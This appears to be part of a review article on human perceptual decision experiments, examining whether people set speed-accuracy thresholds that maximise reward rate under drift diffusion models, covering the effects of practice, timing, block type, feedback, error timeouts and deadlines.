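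Even the top earners' data favour some weight on accuracy. Correcting for the extra free parameter lowers the ratio from 43 to about 16, which is still evidence against pure reward-rate maximisation. At a weight of 0.15, the longest decisions take 24% of the total delay instead of 19%. The researchers tested each range of error rates separately and did not detect this small excess, which explains how they could also describe the group as matching the theory.

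The weight rises steadily from the highest earners to the lowest, but this doesn't show that low earners care more about accuracy. The weight measures how far a person's decision times lie above the reward-rate curve, and people far above the curve earn less. Any cause of slowness would produce the same ordering, including the caution about misjudging delays that Zacksenhouse and colleagues proposed.

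### The problem with selecting top earners

Bogacz and colleagues concluded that a substantial subset of participants choose thresholds that maximise reward rate, but they identified this subset by its earnings. People whose thresholds are close to the best ones earn more, so a group of high earners should contain many such people whatever they were trying to do. In the asterisk experiment, the distance between a person's thresholds and the best ones correlated at −0.71 with earnings.

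An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 80 equally skilled people ignore reward and differ only in caution, with thresholds spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.35 seconds. For the clear dots with a half-second total delay, the best threshold is 0.114 seconds, so the group's average of 0.20 is 75% too high. Yet the 24 highest earners would all have thresholds between about 0.076 and 0.166 seconds, with an average of 0.121, only 6% above the best. A researcher who examined only those 24 would find close agreement between their average threshold and the theory, even though they had ignored reward.

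Selecting people on half of their trials and testing them on the other half would not solve this. If caution is a stable trait, the people selected will have well-placed thresholds in the second half too.

Bogacz and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that the predictions also depend on the drift diffusion model. If people decided by some other mechanism, the highest earners would need a different balance of speed and accuracy. This is a fair defence of the model, because selecting top earners guarantees that they are near whatever policy pays best, but that policy need not lie on a curve derived from drift diffusion. However, the reply does not establish people's motives, since the people in the invented example would pass the same test.

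The way people adjusted to the delays is better evidence, because selecting people by earnings has little effect on it. A person with clear dots who kept the threshold at 0.15 seconds throughout would lose about 1.5% of earnings when the total delay was half a second and 1% when it was 2 seconds, so ranking people by earnings hardly separates those who adjust from those who don't. But the higher earners in the asterisk experiment changed their behaviour between every pair of conditions except the two with equal total delays. People with fixed thresholds could not produce that pattern. The whole group, which was not selected by earnings, also tended to slow down for longer waits.

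The pay may have made good performance more common. Earlier research had found that a prize for the best performers moves people towards the most rewarding policy when errors carry no penalty. Men's thresholds were slightly closer to the best ones than women's, and Bogacz and colleagues speculate that the $100 prize motivated men more. The evidence for a gender difference was weak, and people's answers to a questionnaire about motivation showed no link with how well they matched the theory.

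### Up to fifteen days of practice

People may be slow in a single session because they have not yet learned the task, so Balci and colleagues trained 17 people, aged 18 to 30, for 13 to 15 daily one-hour sessions. Each session included five 5-minute blocks of moving dots, one for each level of coherence (the share of dots that move together): 0, 4, 8, 16 and 32%. At 0% the display contained no information about the answer. Correct answers earned two cents, and errors carried no penalty. The wait before the next trial varied at random and averaged one second.

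On the first day, people took much longer to decide than was optimal. They became faster over the next few sessions and levelled off after five or six (about 5,000 trials). In the last sessions, their decision times at the three highest coherences did not differ significantly from those on the optimal performance curve, but they were still too slow at 0% and 4% coherence.

Accuracy hardly changed with practice. Drift rates rose, probably because people became better at seeing the motion, while thresholds fell. Their effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out, but both changes shortened decisions, so people earned more mainly by completing more trials.

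Balci and colleagues described the early slowness as a preference for accuracy and used the RRm score to estimate its weight, q, in each session. RRm fitted these data better than RA did, the opposite of the single-session result. The weight fell with practice, and from the tenth session onwards it no longer differed significantly from zero for the three clearest displays. Holmes and Cohen put the remaining weight at about 0.2 from the ninth session onwards, which would lengthen the slowest decisions from 19% to about 25% of the total delay.

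Anything that sped people up towards the curve would lower q, so a falling q does not by itself show that they stopped caring about accuracy. Balci and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the early slowness. People might look longer at first to learn how informative the displays are, or they might assume that errors lose money until they learn from experience that they don't.

Participants stopped speeding up before they reached their fastest possible responses, which is evidence that they were responding to reward and not just getting faster with practice. In separate blocks, they pressed a key as soon as dots appeared, and these responses were faster than their answers about direction. Their thresholds for the direction task settled close to the values that maximise reward rate. Blocks with a response deadline might also have encouraged speed, but the experimenters added these later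 in the study, after most of the improvement.

Results may have differed between clear and unclear displays because the experimenters did not tell participants that some blocks contained no signal. People who expect every display to contain some motion have a reason to keep looking for it, and 0% coherence is hard to distinguish from a faint signal. At the two lowest coherences, response times often formed two clusters, as in Simen's experiment, and the faster cluster again matched the time needed just to detect the dots. People seem to have guessed immediately on some of these trials and searched for motion on others.

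### How much timing explains

The same participants also did a timing task. They watched a blue square until it turned magenta, learned how long this took, and then tried to reproduce the interval by pressing a key. They read out digits that appeared on the square, which made counting difficult. The experimenters measured how imprecise each person's sense of time was by dividing the spread of their responses by the average.

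People who timed a one-second interval less precisely tended to lie further above the optimal performance curve. Timing alone accounted for 45% of the differences between people in their distance from the curve. The accuracy weight alone accounted for 81%, and the two together for 88%. Timing can therefore explain between 7% and 45% of the variation, depending on how much of its overlap with the accuracy weight one attributes to timing.

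Balci and colleagues conclude that timing uncertainty can explain the excess that remains after practice. The regression does not test this directly, because it averages over sessions 2 to 13 and all five coherences, so it includes much of the early slowness. The sample is also small, at 17 people, which gives the 45% a rough 95% confidence interval of 8% to 76%.

Holmes and Cohen describe timing as a better explanation of the deviations than a preference for accuracy. The regressions do not support that ranking, since the accuracy weight predicted the deviations much better. But the comparison favours the accuracy weight, because the researchers derived it from the same deviations it was supposed to explain, whereas they measured timing in a separate task. The regressions therefore cannot establish which cause matters more.

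Participants also reproduced intervals of 2, 4 and 8 seconds, but their precision at these lengths was not reliably related to their distance from the curve. This is puzzling because, if timing errors are proportional to duration, as earlier experiments had found, a person who is imprecise at one second should also be imprecise at two. The link might be specific to one second because that was the average wait in the dots task, or it might be partly a chance result in a small group.

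### One threshold for several difficulties

Most participants in the practice study seem to have used the same threshold for at least the three clearest displays, rather than a different one for each level of coherence, but the statistical evidence for this is mixed. When Balci and colleagues fitted all of each person's data, models with separate thresholds did as well as or better than models with a single threshold. But when they fitted half of the pooled data from the late sessions and tested the result on the other half, the single threshold usually did better.

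Using a single threshold reduced earnings very little. In the late sessions, at the three highest coherences, people earned on average about 98% of what they could have earned with the best threshold for each coherence. The result was similar when the researchers counted only earnings above what immediate guessing would bring.

This is because the best threshold z changes little at intermediate difficulty. In the earlier example with a total delay of 2 seconds, a chooser who used a threshold of 0.64 would lose less than 0.2% of earnings at each of the drift rates 1, 1.45 and 3, even though the signal-to-noise ratio varies ninefold.

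This doesn't extend to a display with no signal, where the best threshold is zero. At a drift rate of zero, the mean decision time is z²/c², so a threshold of 0.64 wastes about 0.41 seconds per trial in the same example and reduces earnings by 17%. Balci and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their participants, who earned about 90% of the maximum at 4% coherence and 78% at 0%.

Holmes and Cohen suggest that choosing a new threshold for each block takes mental effort, which people may reasonably save when the gain would be tiny. A single threshold could then be the best policy once effort is taken into account. This argument works well for the three clearest displays. For the 0% display, the effort would have to outweigh more than a fifth of possible earnings, unless people did not realise that the display was uninformative. Holmes and Cohen acknowledge that researchers need an independent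 measure of this effort, without which it could explain almost any failure to adjust.

### How the best threshold depends on the fitted model

Experimenters can measure how the wait affects speed and accuracy directly from people's response times and error rates, without a model of how they decide. They do need a model to estimate how far a person's threshold is from the best one. They know the wait and the timeout, but must estimate the signal-to-noise ratio and the time for perception and movement from the same responses they use to estimate the person's threshold.

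The pure and extended versions of the drift diffusion model can give quite different estimates. For the participant whose thresholds appear in the table above, the signal-to-noise ratio is 4.8 per second under the pure model and 11.8 under the extended model, calculated from that model's average drift. The estimated time for perception and movement is 0.346 seconds under the pure model and 0.372 under the extended model. That 26-millisecond difference is about a fifth of this person's average decision time with the half-second wait, which was only about 0.13 seconds.

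The choice of model also affected the results for the dots group as a whole. Average thresholds were significantly too high in two of the four delay conditions under the pure model, and in all four under the extended model. Both models showed an error in the same direction, and their individual estimates correlated well (0.92 for thresholds), so the general finding of excess caution is fairly secure. The size of the excess is less certain, partly because all these fits keep the threshold constant during a trial, the problem that *Of monkeys and men* raises.

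Even a perfect estimate of the threshold would not reveal the person's goal. In the half-second condition, someone who dislikes errors, someone who allows for having misjudged the wait and someone who is still learning could all have the same threshold. Malhotra and colleagues stress that researchers need an explicit reward structure to work out the best policy, and criticise the common instruction to be "as fast and accurate as possible". These experiments paid people for correct answers in limited time, but Balci and colleagues also told their participants to decide as quickly and accurately as possible on each trial, which may have given some of them a reason to value accuracy apart from the money.

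People can also adjust to goals other than reward rate. In a 1988 experiment, Busemeyer and Rapoport asked participants to earn more by minimising a weighted sum of time and errors, and the participants chose thresholds close to the best ones for that goal. Someone who comes close to the highest reward rate when an experimenter pays for it may therefore be good at following incentives, and might set the threshold quite differently without payment.

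## Human experiments that vary block length, feedback and error timeouts

The experiments by Simen, Bogacz, Balci and their colleagues all used timed blocks, where the threshold that earns the most points per minute also earns the most in total. The faint dots of the earlier examples (ã = 1 per second) show how block type matters when total delays are 1.3 seconds after a correct answer and 2.3 seconds after an error. At the best threshold, an extra second of looking in a timed block uses up time worth about 0.42 points. In a block of 40 trials, the same second delays the later trials but removes none, so no points are lost.

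Researchers therefore expected people to come closer to the best reward rate in timed blocks, where they only have to collect as many points as possible. To reach the best rate in a fixed-trial block, people have to ignore the total and think about points per minute, even though a slower and more careful approach would visibly raise their score. Research on monkeys also encouraged this expectation. *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* notes that monkey experiments usually run for a set time and that researchers have often concluded the animals behave almost optimally. Most experiments on human decisions end after a set number of trials, so the apparent difference between the species could come from the design.

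### Younger and older adults at three difficulties

Starns and Ratcliff studied how age affects the threshold in two papers, from 2010 and 2012. In the 2010 paper, the next trial came 0.25 to 0.75 seconds after a correct answer, depending on the experiment, and an error added 0.3 seconds to that delay. *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, a 2019 paper by Evans, Bennett and Brown, summarises the result: younger adults' thresholds were close to optimal, and older adults' thresholds were further above optimal.

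In the 2012 experiment, participants judged numbers of objects at three levels of difficulty, each in separate blocks. Some participants worked in 30-second blocks and others in blocks of 40 trials. The wait before the next trial was only 0.4 seconds, whether the answer was right or wrong. Younger adults were too cautious in most conditions, and older adults in all of them.

Participants' thresholds also did not fall as the task became harder, and some rose, whereas with a wait this short the threshold that maximises reward rate falls with difficulty over most of the range. If perception and movement take 0.3 seconds, the total delay is 0.7 seconds. With the noise c fixed at 1, the best threshold z is then about 0.40 at drift rates of 3 and 2, but only 0.30 at a drift rate of 1, which corresponds to a harder task.

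In this example, someone who keeps the threshold at 0.40 when the drift rate drops from 2 to 1 loses about 1% of the possible earnings, and their error rate rises from 17% to 31%. To keep the error rate at 17%, they would have to double the threshold to 0.80 and would lose 18% of those earnings. A wish to stay accurate can explain why someone raises the threshold, but a wish to save the effort of choosing a new one cannot, because that person would keep the old one.

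Older adults are cautious in many other studies too. The meta-analysis *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* found that they set thresholds about 0.73 standard deviations higher than younger adults, regardless of the type of task or its difficulty. Some of that extra caution may be appropriate for maximising reward rate. The analysis also found that older adults take longer over perception and movement, which lengthens the total delay and so raises the best threshold. For the faint dots, increasing the total delay from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds raises the best threshold by about 12%. But older adults also gathered evidence more slowly in perceptual tasks, which lowers the best threshold when the display is hard. Researchers therefore can't treat a higher threshold in older people as a mistake without comparing it with the best threshold for people with the same abilities.

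With practice, older adults' thresholds can fall close to those of younger people, according to evidence cited in the review *Integrating computational modeling, neuroimaging, and neuromodulation to decompose perceptual decision-making*.

In the 2012 experiment, people in timed blocks came closer to the best thresholds than people in fixed-trial blocks, as researchers had expected. But Starns and Ratcliff also told people in timed blocks to maximise reward rate and ignore their errors, and reported the number of correct answers after every block. People in fixed-trial blocks had neither the goal nor the feedback. The advantage could have come from any of these differences. Starns and Ratcliff included both kinds of block mainly to check that the age difference was robust, and they drew no strong conclusion about the advantage.

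### Telling people how to improve

In 2017, Evans and Brown asked 85 people to judge moving dots for 24 blocks. They told everyone to earn points as fast as they could, but gave one group one-minute blocks and the other 40-trial blocks. Every block had the same difficulty, with 10% of the dots moving together, so a constant threshold was the best policy. They excluded 26 people who answered fewer than 70% of trials correctly.

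There were three levels of feedback, and everyone learned after each trial whether their answer was right. *Are there jumps in evidence accumulation* explains that at the end of a block, the low-feedback groups were told only that it was over, while the medium-feedback groups also received a summary of their performance. For the high-feedback groups, Evans and Brown used a simplified diffusion model to estimate each person's best threshold, then advised that person how to change their balance of speed and accuracy.

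All the groups started with thresholds that were too high and moved towards the best ones. Groups that got more feedback moved faster and ended up closer. By the later blocks, after less than half an hour on the task, the typical threshold in the high-feedback groups was very near the best one. Balci's participants, who got no such feedback, had needed five or six daily sessions to level off.

These results make it hard to argue that people are unable to set a low enough threshold. A participant who can follow advice to speed up has the necessary control, and must previously have lacked either the knowledge or the wish to use it. The experiment can't show which, because an experimenter who advises people how to earn more points also implies that a few more errors are acceptable. Someone who dislikes errors may need that permission more than the information. The high-feedback groups also didn't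 have to find the best threshold, because the researchers had calculated it for them.

Even then, a small excess remained. Evans and Brown tested the block that looked closest to optimal, which came near the end of the session in the group with the most feedback and a fixed number of trials. The data were still 12.6 times as probable under a model in which people's thresholds differed from the optimal ones as under a model in which they matched exactly.

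People in fixed-trial blocks earned more per minute and set thresholds closer to optimal than people in timed blocks, the reverse of what Starns and Ratcliff had found. Because the stated goal for both groups was now to maximise reward rate, Evans and Brown suggested that instructions had mattered more than block type in the earlier work.

### A task that suits cautious people

Evans, Bennett and Brown (2019) suspected that fast designs make ordinary caution look excessive. To test this, they changed the task rather than trying to change how cautious people were. They used a long error timeout, so the next trial began 2.6 seconds after a wrong answer, compared with 0.8 seconds after a right one. Eighty students took part online, and the researchers analysed data from 79 of them.

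Participants again began with thresholds that were too high. After about ten of the 20 blocks, their thresholds stopped changing and the average was close to the best value, but individuals differed widely. The researchers compared models of each person's last ten blocks and classified 24 people as too cautious, 24 as too hasty and only 21 as optimal. A freely varying threshold best described the other ten. For the group as a whole, a model in which everybody used the best threshold fitted worse than models in which everybody was too cautious or everybody was too hasty.

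This spread matters because two different groups could produce the same average. If people had adjusted their thresholds to earn more, most of them should have ended up near the best threshold. If they had instead brought their usual level of caution to the task, the best threshold might have fallen in the middle of the range by chance, with about as many people above it as below. The even split between cautious and hasty participants fits the second explanation better.

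The task alone can change the conclusion about a participant, and a hypothetical example shows by how much. Suppose a person viewing the faint dots always uses a normalised threshold of 0.82 seconds, whatever the delays, and takes 0.3 seconds for perception and movement. The table shows the results for this person under the delays from several experiments.

| Experiment whose delays apply | Wait after an error | Best normalised threshold | Excess in the person's threshold | Earnings lost |
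|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starns and Ratcliff, 2012 | 0.4 s | 0.30 s | 177% | 19% |
| Evans and Brown | 0.9 s | 0.46 s | 80% | 9% |
| Taylor and colleagues, third experiment | 1.0 s | 0.48 s | 69% | 5% |
| Taylor and colleagues, first two experiments | 2.0 s | 0.71 s | 15% | 0.5% |
| Evans, Bennett and Brown | 2.6 s | 0.82 s | none | none |

This person makes errors on 16% of trials in every row and never responds to the delays. A researcher would report severe excess caution using the first set of delays, but optimal behaviour using the last. Agreement with the best threshold in one task is therefore weak evidence that people maximise reward rate. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about the studies with the most favourable results, whose participants may have been near the optimum "by default, rather than by choice".

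The argument is limited because Evans, Bennett and Brown ran only one set of delays and compared their results with other laboratories' experiments, which also differed in the clarity of the dots, the instructions and the pay. In some settings, people do respond to delays. Participants in Simen's and Bogacz's experiments slowed down when the wait was longer, which the person in the table would never do. A more plausible account is that people have a preferred level of caution and move only part of the way from it towards the level the task rewards.

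Evans, Bennett and Brown had hoped to make people too hasty on average, but their timeout was too short. A longer one would better test whether people adjust to reward. With a 10-second wait after errors, the best threshold for the faint dots rises to about 1.46 seconds, so someone who stayed at 0.82 would be 44% too low. People who were adjusting to reward would become much more careful. Timeouts may also help people learn. *When humans behave like monkeys* (2019) reports that delays in feedback, together with extensive practice, made people's fast decisions more efficient.

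### Block type and instructions compared directly

Taylor and colleagues ran three online experiments to address the unresolved conflict over block type. Students judged dots for course credit in 20 blocks of either 60 seconds or 40 trials.

In the first two experiments, the researchers crossed block type with instructions. Half of the groups were given no particular goal, and the rest were told to earn as many points as possible per minute. Each error added a second of delay. In the first experiment, which had 101 people in the analysis, participants received feedback on their reward rate from the fourth block onwards. In the second, which had 182, they received no information between blocks about their performance. In both, the researchers excluded people who were right on fewer than 60% of trials, which removed nearly a quarter of the first sample and a fifth of the second.

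All eight groups set their thresholds too high but moved towards the best threshold over the session. In the first experiment, the group that came closest worked in fixed-trial blocks and had no stated goal, a combination that should have encouraged the most caution. Even that group's typical threshold stayed above the range of plausible best values. Thresholds were further above the best values in the second experiment, perhaps because participants received no feedback, although the two experiments also recruited at different universities.

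Taylor and colleagues compared the groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They followed the convention that a factor below 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one between 10 and 100 is strong. The table shows the comparisons between groups given the same instructions.

| Groups compared | Any difference, against none | Fixed-trial group closer to the optimum, against timed group closer |
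|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no stated goal | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| First experiment, points per minute | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| Second experiment, no stated goal | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| Second experiment, points per minute | 0.94 | 3.6 |

The numbers in the middle column are all close to 1, so the data barely distinguish a difference between block types from no difference. The right-hand column compares the two possible directions of a difference, on the assumption that one exists. A factor of 3 or 4 there favours the direction in which fixed-trial blocks bring people closer to the best reward rate, but it isn't evidence that block type matters. The direction is consistent, which counts against the old assumption that timed blocks bring people closer to that rate.

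The largest Bayes factor in either experiment came from comparing two groups in the second experiment that differed in both block type and goal. One group had fixed-trial blocks and a points-per-minute goal, and the other had timed blocks and no goal. The data were 12.7 times as probable if the first group was closer to the optimum than if the groups did not differ. This factor fell to 4.0 after the researchers adjusted for a weakness in how the method treats values near zero.

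Differences in skill also complicate the first experiment. The timed group with no stated goal was right on 72% of trials, with a median response time of 0.88 seconds. The matching fixed-trial group was more accurate, at 79%, and faster, at 0.76 seconds. Extra caution makes people slower but more accurate, so it can't explain why the timed group did worse on both measures. Its members must have extracted less evidence from the dots, which lowers their best threshold. The same threshold would therefore exceed the best one by more in this group than in the other. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this group's poor performance may have produced the apparent advantage of fixed-trial blocks. In the second experiment, where the groups were closer in skill, all four earned about 24 or 25 points a minute.

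Crüwell and Evans (2021), in *Preregistration in diverse contexts*, had already analysed the data from the two groups with no stated goal in the first experiment. They published their analysis plan in advance and fitted the pure diffusion model. Taylor and colleagues used the extended version, which includes variation from trial to trial. Crüwell and Evans found strong evidence of excess caution but no clear difference between the block types. The 4.4 in the table is therefore not an independent result, and it depends partly on the choice of model.

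### Ignoring errors

The third experiment tried to recreate the conditions in which Starns and Ratcliff had found an advantage for timed blocks. It had only two groups, and the analysis included 58 people in total. Taylor and colleagues told the timed-block group to maximise reward rate and ignore errors, using instructions adapted from the 2012 study. The fixed-trial group again had no stated goal. Taylor and colleagues also removed the error timeout, so every answer led to the same one-second wait.

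This time the timed group came closer to the best threshold. The data were 4.24 times as probable under the hypothesis that the timed group was closer as under the hypothesis that the fixed-trial group was. But the Bayes factor for any difference between the groups was only 1.14, and the pure diffusion model gave weak evidence for no difference. The timed group did not earn more either, collecting about 26.6 points a minute compared with about 27.1 for the fixed-trial group.

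It is unclear from this design which change mattered, because the two groups differed in block type, goal and instructions about errors. The second experiment had compared a similar pair, a timed group with a points-per-minute goal and a fixed-trial group without one, and found evenly balanced evidence, with a factor of 1.03. The shift towards the timed group in the third experiment may therefore come from telling people to ignore errors, or from removing the timeout. If the instruction was responsible, the result would fit the idea that people are slow partly because they dislike being wrong.

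Some people also adjust little when the timeout is removed. For the faint dots, removing it lowers the accuracy that maximises reward rate from 81% to 72%. Yet fixed-trial participants with no stated goal were right on 82.6% of trials in the second experiment, which had the timeout, and on 82.3% in the third, which did not. Their median response time fell only from 0.88 to 0.82 seconds. As a result, both groups in the third experiment were further above the best threshold than the groups in the first two, much like the invented person whose threshold never changes. The comparison is imperfect because different people took part and only those in the third experiment received feedback after each block.

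Bogacz's participants adjusted much more than Taylor's, but they experienced several delays in one session and could notice when the pace changed. Each of Taylor's participants experienced only one set of delays. Bogacz also paid for correct answers, while Taylor's students received the same course credit whatever they scored. Taylor and colleagues doubt that money is essential, because people readily become faster or more careful when an experimenter simply asks them to.

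The lack of payment may partly explain why fixed-trial blocks did not make people more cautious. Students who gained nothing tangible from a higher total may have hurried so they could leave sooner, which could offset some of the caution these blocks should encourage. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the wish to leave cannot be the main motive, because people who cared only about leaving would have responded too fast, and every group responded too slowly.

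A falling threshold does not prove that people are learning to increase their reward rate. Taylor and colleagues caution that fatigue or boredom could also make people less careful during a session, and because everybody started with too high a threshold, this would also move them closer to the optimum. Evans and Brown's results offer some evidence of learning, since thresholds fell faster in the groups with more feedback, although those groups had also received advice. A task with a 10-second wait after errors would distinguish the explanations, because most people would probably start below the best threshold. Learning should then raise their thresholds, while fatigue and boredom should still lower them.

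## Human experiments in which the best threshold changes

To test whether people adjust their caution to a task's rewards or keep to their usual level, researchers can change the best threshold and check whether each person's threshold moves with it. They have done this by changing how much delays or errors reduce the reward, or by changing the quality of the evidence, sometimes in the middle of a decision.

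### Hidden deadlines

In the hidden-deadline experiment by Kira and colleagues, the four participants judged moving dots by looking towards a target on the left or the right. A correct answer earned a point and an error lost one, so guessing earned nothing on average. A two-second pause followed each answer. The experimenters told participants to earn as many points per minute as possible and showed them this rate after every trial. Six strengths of motion appeared in random order, from pure noise to about half the dots moving together.

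The participants practised until their earnings were stable and then completed ten 13-minute baseline sessions. In the next 20 sessions, half of the trials had a hidden deadline. If the participant had not answered by then, the trial stopped just as it did after a blink. Nobody told the participants about the change.

Participants sped up and lost only 1.4% to 4.3% of trials, instead of the roughly 10% they would have lost at their old speed. Their response times fell by an average of 34% on pure-noise trials and 9% on the easiest ones. These response times come from trials without deadlines, because deadlines remove the slowest responses and would lower the average even if nobody had sped up. Accuracy dropped slightly in all four participants, but the drop was statistically reliable only in their combined data.

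Three of the four sped up by 15–40% within the first session with deadlines, after only 9 to 12 cancelled trials. People also answered faster just after a cancellation than just before it. Part of that difference would have appeared anyway, because cancellations tend to come during slow spells, which usually end by themselves.

When the experimenters removed the deadlines for the last ten sessions, three people slowed down again, though not quite to their original speed. Practice alone therefore cannot explain why they had sped up.

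### Recovering the shape of the threshold

The larger speed-up on hard trials does not by itself show that thresholds fell more steeply. Suppose a participant has drift rates between 0 and about 8, with the noise c set to 1, and takes 0.3 seconds for perception and movement, all typical values from the fits. If this person lowered a flat threshold from 1 to 0.75, response times would fall by 34% on pure-noise trials and 7% on the easiest ones, almost exactly the observed pattern.

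If the threshold is flat and the drift rate is constant, quick and slow answers to the same display are equally accurate. In the experiment, slow answers were less accurate than quick ones, and the difference grew after the deadlines began. A falling threshold produces this pattern because late answers are based on less evidence.

Researchers often estimate a falling threshold by assuming a particular curve and fitting it. Kira and colleagues avoided this by working backwards from the times at which people answered:

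1. They chose provisional values for three quantities: how much the drift rate rises with motion strength, and the mean and spread of the time taken by perception and movement.
2. They subtracted the mean from each response time to estimate the decision time, then calculated what share of decisions ended at each moment.
3. Starting from zero evidence, they calculated how the evidence would spread over the next half-millisecond for each strength of motion.
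4. They placed the threshold so that the share of trials crossing it in that half-millisecond matched the share of decisions that ended then.
5. They repeated the last two steps until every trial had ended. They then adjusted the three quantities to make the person's actual choices and response times as probable as possible.

In tests on simulated data, the method recovered flat, falling and wavy thresholds. The thresholds it found for the four participants fell during a trial, and were lower and fell more steeply once the deadlines began. Each person's curve had its own shape. Stretching or shrinking someone's baseline curve usually predicted their later behaviour better than doing the same with another person's curve, but four people are too few to establish that the shape is a personal trait.

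The method assumes that the drift rate is the same on every trial with a given motion strength. If drift varies, slow answers will be less accurate even with a flat threshold, and the method may wrongly estimate a falling one. There is no obvious reason why a hidden deadline would make drift more variable, so the estimated change between phases is more trustworthy than the estimated steepness of the fall in either phase.

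The researchers solved the Bellman equation for each person to find the best thresholds. Both the best thresholds and the participants' own thresholds were lower with deadlines than without. Because half the trials had no deadline, the hidden deadlines made waiting riskier at first and then less risky. For one participant, the risk of cancellation peaked at about 56% per second roughly 1.45 seconds after the dots appeared. By 2.7 seconds it had fallen below 5% per second, since a trial that had lasted that long probably had no deadline.

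The participants earned about 99% of the maximum both with and without deadlines, and three would have earned less with deadlines if they had kept their old thresholds. But the participants would have earned almost as much with other thresholds. In the baseline sessions, the typical participant in the example above could use any flat threshold between 0.75 and 1.1 and earn within 1% of what the best flat threshold gives, although mean decision time rises from 0.36 to 0.68 seconds across that range.

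### Announced deadlines

People who know a deadline is coming do not always lower their thresholds during a trial. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* tested this with moving dots. If a person's threshold falls to zero as the deadline approaches, their slowest answers should be little better than guesses. People who are less certain when the deadline will arrive should also start lowering their thresholds earlier.

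Participants' accuracy declined only slightly near the deadline and stayed well above chance, and a model with a constant threshold described the data well. The decline was unrelated to how precisely each person judged time, which does not support the idea that poor timing explains why people miss the best policy.

One possible explanation is that perceptual decisions end too quickly for people to change the threshold while making them. Another is that lowering a constant threshold for the whole block already lets people meet most deadlines, leaving little to gain from also lowering it during each trial. The hidden-deadline experiment also mixed six difficulties, including pure noise, and such a mixture favours a falling threshold even without deadlines.

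### Watching the evidence on the screen

In the pigeon task described earlier, Kalburge and colleagues showed the evidence on the screen, so they didn't have to infer the threshold. The pigeon starts in the middle and takes five steps a second, and the participant presses a key to predict which pile of seeds it will reach. The threshold is the pigeon's position when the participant presses the key, on a scale from 0 at the centre of the screen to 1 at the edge.

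To allow for the time needed to press a key, the researchers found the delay for each person, between zero and four steps, that best matched the pigeon's side of the screen to the person's choices. When conditions stayed the same, the resulting thresholds were nearly constant, falling very slightly during a trial. The measured thresholds varied between trials about as much as they did in simulations with a fixed threshold, so most of that variation was probably measurement error.

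Three versions of the task had 60 participants each. Every block ended after 600 steps, including one step to start each trial. In the first version, participants earned one coin for a correct answer in each of the three blocks below, but the cost of an error differed between blocks.

| Block | Cost of an error | Effect on the best threshold | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing extra | Low, because quick guesses pay well | Used their lowest thresholds |
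| 2 | 4 coins | About 0.4, with similar earnings over a wide range above the steep part of the curve | Raised the threshold by a median of 0.08 |
| 3 | 30 steps | Little effect of the threshold on earnings | Made no consistent change from block 2 |

In the second block, a correct guess gains one coin and a wrong guess loses four, so a person has to be right 80% of the time to break even. Most participants responded by waiting for the pigeon to move further, which is the best response according to the theory.

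People with low thresholds in the first block tended to have low thresholds in the second (rank correlation 0.68), and thresholds in the second and third blocks were similarly correlated (0.63). This fits the earlier suggestion that people have a preferred level of caution and adjust only partly from it. But everyone did the three blocks in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the changes between blocks.

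The payment scheme may also have made it sensible to settle for a threshold that was good enough. The paper's methods section describes a $1 bonus for each block in which a participant earned at least 80% of what an ideal player would earn, which would give participants no financial reason to improve beyond 80%. The results section instead describes the bonus as proportional to the coins earned, which would reward every improvement.

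### Distance on the screen and strength of evidence

The first version also included blocks with stronger evidence, in which the pigeon moved towards the correct pile by an average of 0.15 per step, compared with 0.05 in the weak blocks. The random part of each step had a standard deviation of 0.15 in both kinds of block. People set higher thresholds in the weak blocks, and a shift in that direction raises reward rate under these payoffs.

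"Higher" here means further from the centre of the screen, not that the person waited for stronger evidence. At distance x, the log odds that the pigeon is on the correct side are 2Ax/c², where A is the average of its steps and c is their standard deviation. This is about 4.4x in the weak blocks and 13.3x in the strong ones.

| Pigeon's distance from the centre | Chance of being right, weak evidence | Chance of being right, strong evidence |
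|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 99.5% |

To be equally sure in both kinds of block, a person has to let the pigeon go three times as far when the evidence is weak. Someone who answers when the pigeon reaches 0.4 in the weak blocks and 0.25 in the strong ones has a higher on-screen threshold in the weak blocks but is right less often, 86% of the time compared with 97%. A reward-rate maximiser will often accept lower confidence when the evidence is weak, because gaining more takes so long.

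Because the noise is the same in these two kinds of block, distance on the screen corresponds to the threshold z in the drift diffusion model. Distances in the third version of the task are on a different scale, since its pigeon took steadier steps. In weak blocks, a distance of 0.3 gives 79% confidence in the first version but 92% in the third.

People had higher thresholds in weak blocks, answering at greater distances even when the researchers compared decisions that had taken equally long. This also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that people used the same falling threshold in every block. If they had, they would have answered at shorter distances when the evidence was weak, because those decisions take longer.

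### When easy and hard trials are mixed

In the second version, weak and strong trials appeared at random within a block, and people used about the same threshold for both. Kalburge and colleagues compare this with the policy of someone who can recognise the strength of the evidence immediately. According to their simulations, such a person should use a higher threshold on strong trials, because the limited number of steps improves accuracy more on those trials.

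That standard is hard to meet because participants could learn the strength of the evidence only by watching the pigeon. Their thresholds did not fall more steeply in mixed blocks than in blocks with one strength. But even the weak trials were informative, so the best threshold may hardly have fallen either. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether people were trying to maximise reward rate.

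Malhotra and colleagues made the predicted fall in the threshold much larger by including trials with no information. In their first experiment, 24 people guided a Pacman figure through a series of forks in a path. An arrow appeared every 200 milliseconds, pointing up or down, and the participant could answer at any time. In easy games, 70% of the arrows pointed to the reward, while in difficult games 50% did, so they were useless. Mixed games included both easy and difficult trials without telling participants which was which. The next fork came three seconds after a correct answer and ten seconds after an error.

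The researchers knew which arrows each person had seen. For every arrow, they recorded whether the person answered or kept waiting, and estimated how this depended on the number of arrows so far and on how far one direction led the other. They then calculated the lead at which the person was equally likely to answer or wait, and how quickly that lead changed during a trial. The analysis included 22 of the participants.

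In mixed games, people were right to lower their thresholds, which fell by very roughly one arrow for every two that appeared. Their thresholds also fell in easy games, by about one arrow for every five, even though the best threshold there is constant.

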